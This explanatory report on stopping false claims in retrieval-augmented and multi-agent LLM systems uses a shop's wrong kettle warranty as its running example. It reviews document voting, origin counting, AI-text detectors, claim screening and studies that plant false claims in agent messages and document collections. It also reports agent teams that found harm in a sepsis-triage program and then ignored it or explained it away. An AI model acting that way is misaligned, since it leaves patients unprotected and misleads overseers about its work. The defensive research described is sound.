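When a model reads five documents together, one false passage can affect how it interprets the rest. To avoid this, another approach has the model answer from each document alone and then combines the answers. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes an early system of this kind, RobustRAG, which combines the responses by their keywords or while writing the final answer. The vote that Pan and colleagues tested is similar but uses groups of passages.

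This limits each document to one vote. It also requires a model call for every document, and it works poorly when the answer depends on several of them. For example, to decide whether a repair is covered, the assistant needs the purchase date from the order record and the warranty period from the policy. The shop could avoid this problem by splitting the question first, then voting only on the warranty period.

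Later systems relax the one-document rule. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples small sets of three texts and combines the results, and *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples documents in proportion to their reliability. Both aim for a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of corrupted documents can't change the answer much. The default test in *PRA-RAG* plants false text in one of eight results (20%, rounded down). A shop that saves its assistant's answers may have more false documents than true ones about a kettle, and then an ordinary vote will produce the false answer.

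### Counting independent origins

Suppose a search for the K200's warranty returns these five documents:

| Document | Warranty | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's warranty policy | 24 months | The shop's own decision |
| Manufacturer's product page | 24 months | The manufacturer's terms |
| Ticket 212 | 36 months | The assistant's unsupported answer |
| Ticket 340 | 36 months | Ticket 212 |
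| Help article | 36 months | Tickets 212 and 340 |

If each document gets one vote, 36 months beats the correct figure, 24 months, by three votes to two. But all three documents that give 36 months go back to one unsupported answer. The correct figure wins by two votes to one if each independent origin gets one vote instead.

Taking a majority vote across documents reduces errors only when the documents' errors are independent. If each of five independent documents has a 20% chance of giving the same false figure, the chance that at least three do so is about 6%. If all five are copied from one document, the chance is still 20%, and their agreement makes the answer look much more reliable than it is.

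The count depends on tracing origins correctly. If the shop had copied its policy from the manufacturer's page, the count would be tied at one to one, and the shop would need a rule about which source has authority over its warranties. For this question, that rule is better than any vote. Counting origins is more useful where no single source is authoritative, as with reports that a kettle's lid tends to crack.

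The shop can trace the origins of its own text by giving each document a provenance record, with the same kind of links that it saves for agents' cases. Answers that the assistant wrote from memory should all count as one origin, even if none copied another, because the model may have made the same mistake every time.

On the open web, software has to infer copying from links, dates, similar wording or shared mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested a simple filter that compared wording. When the top five passages were too similar, it replaced the most repetitive one with the next result. Answers were at least as accurate as without the filter, but human-written text still became rarer over the ten rounds. A model can also easily reword a false claim enough to evade such a filter.

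### Filtering by origin with detectors and watermarks

A stricter approach removes all AI-written text from the results. This requires a detector, which is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing. Pan and colleagues trained one on text similar to their test data, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.998. A detector trained on other GPT-3 text about Wikipedia topics reached only 0.51 to 0.65, and a shop that searches the web can't know which models wrote the pages it finds.

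Chen and colleagues used an existing AI-text detector to choose the top five passages. On one dataset, more than 30% of the results were still human-written after ten rounds, compared with almost none without a filter. But the answers became less accurate on all four datasets, and on one the score fell by more than 14%. The researchers suspect that the detector discarded good human-written passages by mistake. Removing correct AI-written passages could also have lowered accuracy.

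A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's operator adds to text as the model generates it. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to split the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can later count the favoured tokens. A 200-token text without the watermark should contain about 100 of them, give or take 7, so a text of that length with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark.

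The count is much less reliable for short texts. A 12-token sentence, about as long as the false warranty claim, would contain nine or more favoured tokens by chance about 7% of the time. Rewriting also weakens the pattern, and the method can't identify text from models whose operators don't use it.

Whether a model wrote a text is a poor guide to whether the text is true. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the compiled documents were correct more often than the original web pages, but a perfect filter for AI-written text would remove them. Such a filter is mainly useful for stopping a collection from filling up with copies of a model's own answers. The shop doesn't need a detector or a watermark for this, because its software can label every ticket and article when the assistant writes it.

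### Evidence from chatbots in use

Public chatbots search the web, which nobody has cleared of false statements. In August 2025, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, blamed the move to live web search, because the chatbots often treated unreliable pages as credible. But if all the other responses were correct, the share of correct answers also rose, from about half to 65%.

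A year later, the results were better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test using questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact published less reassuring evidence in August 2026. From February, it asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim it was checking, once just before publishing its article on the claim and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, some of them shared by several models.

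Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. Most involved fake or mislabelled images and videos, and checking those takes different skills from reading documents. Full Fact also queried the models through developers' interfaces. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT and that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images or videos.

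In a case that closely matches the shop's problem, a Gemini model was asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over his priorities. It correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then claimed that the King had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

Published corrections can improve models' answers. Of the 39 errors on Full Fact's list, 33 came in the first round of questions, before its articles appeared, and six came in the second round, afterwards. Five of the six repeated an earlier mistake, and the other was new. On several topics, including a fake photograph of a damaged aircraft window, every model that had been wrong answered correctly once the article was online, and some cited Full Fact. Some of the answers might have changed anyway, because models vary between attempts and other outlets were covering the same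 stories.

The shop can use the same remedy in its own collection. Besides removing the false tickets, it can add a short page, taken from the policy, that says "The K200 kettle has a 24-month warranty". The search can then find a true passage that matches the customer's question as closely as the false ones did.

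## Stopping false claims from passing between agents

A message from one agent goes straight into the next agent's context, whereas a false page in a collection has no effect until a search retrieves it. The refunds agent reads the support agent's claim of a 36-month warranty even if it would not have looked up the warranty period. Two 2026 studies measured what happens to errors in such exchanges, and their results seem to conflict.

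### Errors that shrink along a chain

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of two or three models drawn from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. The 500 runs covered ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model after the first received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split the answers into claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score is based on how well the claims matched reference facts and on a judge model's verdicts, so it isn't the share of claims that were false.

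In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, and accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The table shows what happened to claims from one model to the next.

| What the next model did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Repeated a false claim | 21.3% |
| Weakened a false claim | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
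| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Distorted or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed a claim's meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

Most changes were improvements, but deleting a claim lowers the hallucination score even if it removes useful detail. A single model that first retrieved documents was more accurate than the chain (0.80 or 0.82, depending on the table in the paper), although its hallucination score was higher.

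The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 probably exaggerates the benefit of review. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for the first position, and Llama's equals the average for the third, so the main runs seem to have used the models in a fixed order. Llama may write fewer unsupported claims regardless of its position. When the researchers varied the order, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, so reading the other models' answers seems to have lowered its score by 0.08 or 0.09, compared with the fall of 0.15 in the main runs.

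### Errors that take over a system

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed single false claims through six popular toolkits for building multi-agent systems. LangChain and MetaGPT pass work along a chain of agents. CrewAI and LangGraph use a supervisor that hands out tasks and collects results. AutoGen and CAMEL put all agents in one shared conversation.

To imitate an ordinary error, the researchers gave the first agent an outdated notice about a data source that had moved. In five of the six toolkits, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did. The teams' reviewers did not reliably stop the error.

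This was a harsh test because the notice was in the agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues put false claims into ordinary messages during data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. Plain false claims rarely reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics, at 47% of runs. When the researchers reworded the claims to look like a normal part of the receiving agent's job, the claims reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five toolkits and 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

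### Natural errors and planted ones

The models in *Hallucination Cascade* were improving answers about subjects they already knew, and nobody had planted the errors in the main runs. The agents in *From Spark to Fire* each had a separate job and could not use general knowledge to check whether a particular data source had moved. The studies also measured different things. A chain can lower the average score of an answer and still pass on a false claim, as models did with about a fifth of the claims in the table above.

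The kettle error arises naturally, but it shares two features with the planted claims that spread. The refunds agent has no information that contradicts a 36-month warranty, and a sentence about warranty cover is the kind of message the support agent is supposed to send it. The shop therefore shouldn't count on later agents to correct the error.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) compared runs of the same system with and without planted errors. Six agents, based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions and read one another's answers over five rounds. The growth factor in the table is the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first.

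| Condition | Reported growth factor | False claims, round 1 | False claims, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 0.94 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Two agents repeat matching false claims | 1.12 | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| One agent introduces false claims | 1.28 | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| The checker is biased towards accepting false claims | 1.45 | 8.9% | 16.4% |

The columns are inconsistent, since dividing the rates gives growth factors of about 1.6 to 1.8 for the planted errors, well above the reported ones. The exact growth factors are therefore unreliable, but both sets of figures show planted errors growing and natural ones staying level or shrinking. The biased checker did the most harm, though that condition also had the most false claims.

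### Predicting early growth

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model like those used for infectious diseases. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i relies on a false claim. After each round of messages,

new sᵢ = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Π(1 − β × sⱼ)]

The product Π covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The adoption rate, β, is the chance that a message from an agent relying on the claim leads a reader to adopt it. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one message leads agent i to adopt the claim.

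While few agents rely on the claim, their expected number multiplies by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round. Here A is a grid with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 everywhere else. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the size of its largest eigenvalue, and it measures how strongly the network can amplify a claim as messages circulate. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, ρ(A) is the number of agents minus one. The claim grows at first if

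βρ(A) > δ

Suppose the shop has four agents, for support, refunds, stock and customer messages, and all of them read one another's messages. Then ρ(A) is 3. With β = 0.37 and a recovery rate δ of 0.025, βρ(A) is 1.11, far above δ. If only the support agent starts with the false warranty period, the full formula predicts that an average of 2.1 agents will rely on it after one round, 3.0 after two and 3.6 after three.

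Better self-correction could not prevent this early growth, because δ is a probability and can't exceed 1. The shop would have to make adoption less likely or remove some connections. If the agents for refunds, stock and customer messages communicated only with the support agent, ρ(A) would fall to √3, or about 1.73, and βρ(A) to 0.64.

The values of β and δ in this example come from five fully connected agents that passed on a meaningless code word, so they measure how readily agents repeat text. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to false claims in AutoGen and CAMEL, it matched the runs less closely, but the adoption rates were similar, at 0.36 and 0.27, and the recovery rates were 0.01 or less.

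In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the growth condition can't be met at any adoption rate. Yet the two chain toolkits had final adoption of 89% and 100%. The condition describes repeated exchanges, so for a single pass down a chain it makes more sense to multiply the chances of adoption at each step. At the rate of 0.92 that the researchers fitted to a chain, a claim has a 78% chance (0.92³) of surviving three handovers, compared with 5% at a rate of 0.37.

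How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In LangGraph, an error that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents on average. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A team that can't check every message should therefore check the coordinating agent's messages first.

More rounds of discussion and more agents give a claim more chances to spread. In Jamshidi's undefended system, the rate of false claims rose from 8.2% after one round to 16.1% after ten, and from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve. The shop can avoid some of this risk by ending a discussion once the agents have what they need.

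### Screening each message

Xie and colleagues' defence is a program that reads every message before the next agent does. It maintains a provenance record, a graph of claims that includes who made each one, when, and which other claims support or contradict it. Claims in the record are either confirmed or unverified. The program works in four steps:

1. Split the message into atomic claims.
2. Compare each claim with the confirmed claims. Mark it green if they support it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
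3. Look for evidence on some or all of the yellow claims, depending on the setting. Mark those that the evidence confirms green and those that it refutes red.
4. If any claim is red, hold the message and return it to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. Otherwise, send it on with labels on any claims that are still uncertain.

After a fixed number of attempts, the program removes any remaining red claims and sends the rest. It sends claims that are still yellow with a high-risk label and leaves them unverified in the record, so they can't serve as evidence for later claims.

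Suppose the shop has entered its order records and warranty policy as confirmed claims, and the support agent writes to the refunds agent about a leaking kettle:

| Claim in the message | Result |
|---|---|
| The customer bought a K200 in March 2025 | Green: the order record supports it |
| The K200 has a 36-month warranty | Red: the policy gives 24 months |
| The kettle leaks from the base | Yellow: only the customer has reported it |

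The program returns the message to the support agent, which has to correct the warranty period before the refunds agent sees anything. If nobody had entered the policy, the warranty claim would have been yellow and would have passed with a label unless the program looked for evidence.

The "speed" setting looks up none of the yellow claims, "balanced" looks up only those from influential agents such as a supervisor, and "strict" looks up all of them. The table compares these settings with three other defences. A result is safe if it is usable and free of the false claim. Token counts and times are averages over the runs with safe results.

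| Defence | False claim kept out of the result | Safe results | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Guard that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Guard that controls which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim screening, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim screening, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
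| Claim screening, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The two guards kept most false claims out but usually prevented the agents from finishing the job. Claim screening was better at removing the false part of a message while keeping the rest.

All three screening settings kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs on average, but a third of the runs used plain claims, which seldom spread even without screening. On claims worded to fit an agent's role, the speed setting averaged 86%. Its lowest score was 58%, in LangGraph.

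The defence reduced the spread but did not meet the model's condition for stopping it. In AutoGen, the speed setting lowered the fitted adoption rate, β, from 0.26 to 0.05. With ρ(A) at 3, βρ(A) was still 0.15, above the recovery rate of roughly zero. The share of agents that relied on the claim fell from 76% to 17%, but the runs were short, and the model predicts that the claim would keep spreading in longer ones.

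### Finding an error without stopping it

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict defence one at a time:

| Version | False claim kept out of the result | Tokens per run | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 | 41 |
| No blocking or return of messages | 3.1% | 34,991 | 86 |
| No screening or verification | 14.4% | 14,708 | 52 |
| No splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 | 78 |

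Without blocking, the program still screened and verified the claims. It used nearly five times as many tokens as running with no defence, but kept out the false claim in less than one more run per hundred. In the shop, a warning in a log wouldn't help if the refunds agent had already received the message and approved the replacement.

The first comparison must also avoid marking unsupported claims green, because green claims get no further check. On a hand-labelled test set, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked 20.5% of unsupported claims green, while a small NLI model did so for 2.3% and a larger NLI model for none. Judging by the percentages, the set probably contained only 52 claims, so these rates are rough. A developer who chose GPT-4o-mini over the small model for its higher overall accuracy (79% against 71%) would have let more unsupported claims through.

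Jamshidi's defence compares claims with outside evidence, gives less weight to agents that have made more false claims, and temporarily excludes any agent whose rate of false claims passes a threshold. The table shows how much each part helped when the system contained planted errors.

| Defence | False claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 81.2% |
| Exclude unreliable agents | 10.4% | 82.9% |
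| Give unreliable agents less weight | 9.7% | 83.6% |
| Check claims against outside evidence | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| All three | 7.2% | 86.7% |

Outside evidence was the most useful single part, and the other parts depend on it because the software can't identify unreliable agents without verdicts on claims. When Jamshidi made 10% of the verdicts wrong at random, the rate of false claims under the full defence rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. With 30% wrong, it reached 11.9%, about the same as with no defence. Real checkers may do more damage at the same error rate because their mistakes are not random. For example, a checker that misreads the kettle policy will probably do so every time.

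Excluding agents too readily can also lower accuracy. A stricter threshold cut false claims to 6.1%, but it excluded almost two of the six agents on average, and accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.1%. If the support agent's only fault is an old ticket in its context, the shop should correct the ticket instead of ignoring everything the agent reports.

The extra agents add more tokens than the defence does. In a separate comparison, a single agent used 512 tokens per question and made false claims at a rate of 12.6%, while six undefended agents used 3,072 tokens and had a rate of 11.8%. Adding the full defence raised the total to 3,384 tokens. For a simple warranty question, the shop may do better with one agent and a database lookup.

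### An unaltered message can still be false

A provenance record is useful only if nobody can change it unnoticed. Software can protect a message with a hash, a short code computed from its exact text. Changing even one character changes the hash, so a program can detect the change by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the stored one. A digital signature also ties the text to the holder of a secret key, such as the support agent's software.

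*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) reports a test of using hashes to detect changes to stored conversation histories. With each model tested, the check found all 126 altered histories and raised no false alarms. One would expect this from a comparison of exact text, which doesn't depend on the model or the subject.

The same check would accept the false kettle message. If the support agent wrote "36 months" and nobody changed it, the hash and signature are both valid. Giovanny and colleagues state this limit as "Integrity is not truth": a system can correctly store and sign a false statement. The shop should therefore record authorship and evidence separately:

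| Field | Entry for the kettle message |
|---|---|
| Claim | The K200 has a 36-month warranty |
| Author | Support agent |
| Text unchanged | Yes, signature valid |
| Source of the claim | None recorded |
| Checked against | Nothing |
| Status | Unverified |
| Sent to | Refunds agent, stock agent |

A single label such as "verified" would hide the difference between a valid signature and a valid warranty claim. The source field also lets the software count independent sources instead of messages when several agents agree.

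Signatures are still useful because they stop one agent's text from passing as another's and let staff trace a false claim to the agent that introduced it. In a small system where all messages stay inside one program, ordinary access controls and a log that agents can't edit may be enough.

### Making one agent responsible

An agent can notice a problem and still do nothing about it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving the same jobs to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the researchers had chosen data on which no program could do both.

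Teams accepted more missed cases than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the programs that teams wrote had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than those that single agents wrote. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they did find missed cases, they more often ignored them, explained them away or left them to someone else. The gap averaged 24 points across all five models, but shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

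This analysis may overstate the link. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the agents' behaviour after being given each run's final result, although it had to quote evidence for every label. Runs in which agents tested their work may also have differed in other ways.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The table shows the average improvement from other changes.

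| Change to the team | Additional sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Shared group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points |
| One programmer made responsible for safety | 26.4 points |
| Responsible programmer and written specification | 31.8 points |

The responsible programmer could change any file, including the other programmers' work. The written specification did not increase testing, so it seems to have helped by making the agents more cautious.

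In a second job, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, the gaps were smaller, at 3 to 17 points. Combining a responsible agent with a written specification was again the most reliable remedy, though it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. Testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The study used only Anthropic models.

None of these teams received a planted false claim, so the study doesn't measure how well a responsible agent would stop one. But the same behaviour could let the kettle error through if the refunds agent has access to the policy but assumes that checking the warranty is the support agent's job. The shop can make one agent responsible for comparing every approved repair with the policy and let it stop the repair. Its instructions should include a precise rule, such as "Approve a free repair only if the purchase date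 plus the warranty period in the current policy is later than today."

### Undoing a claim that has already spread

Some false claims will pass every check. When staff find one, they need to know which agents received it and what those agents did next. Xie and colleagues' program can reconstruct a claim's path from old message logs, even if the screening wasn't running at the time. The logs have to include the messages each agent read as well as those it wrote.

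The shop should first stop its agents from using or forwarding the claim and pause any actions that depend on it. It can then withdraw and repair whatever followed from the claim, in the same order as for records in a single agent's memory. Each affected agent redoes its part in a fresh context.

Correcting a false claim later leaves more work to redo. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a correction at the second step came after an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds, and one at the sixth step came after 3.9. This measure counts what the agents had already written, so it would rise with delay in almost any system, and it doesn't show that agents resist a late correction more strongly.

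The shop should look up the purchase date and warranty period again immediately before it sends a replacement kettle, even if every earlier message passed its checks. Software can't recall a delivered kettle the way it can cancel a refund that is waiting for approval.
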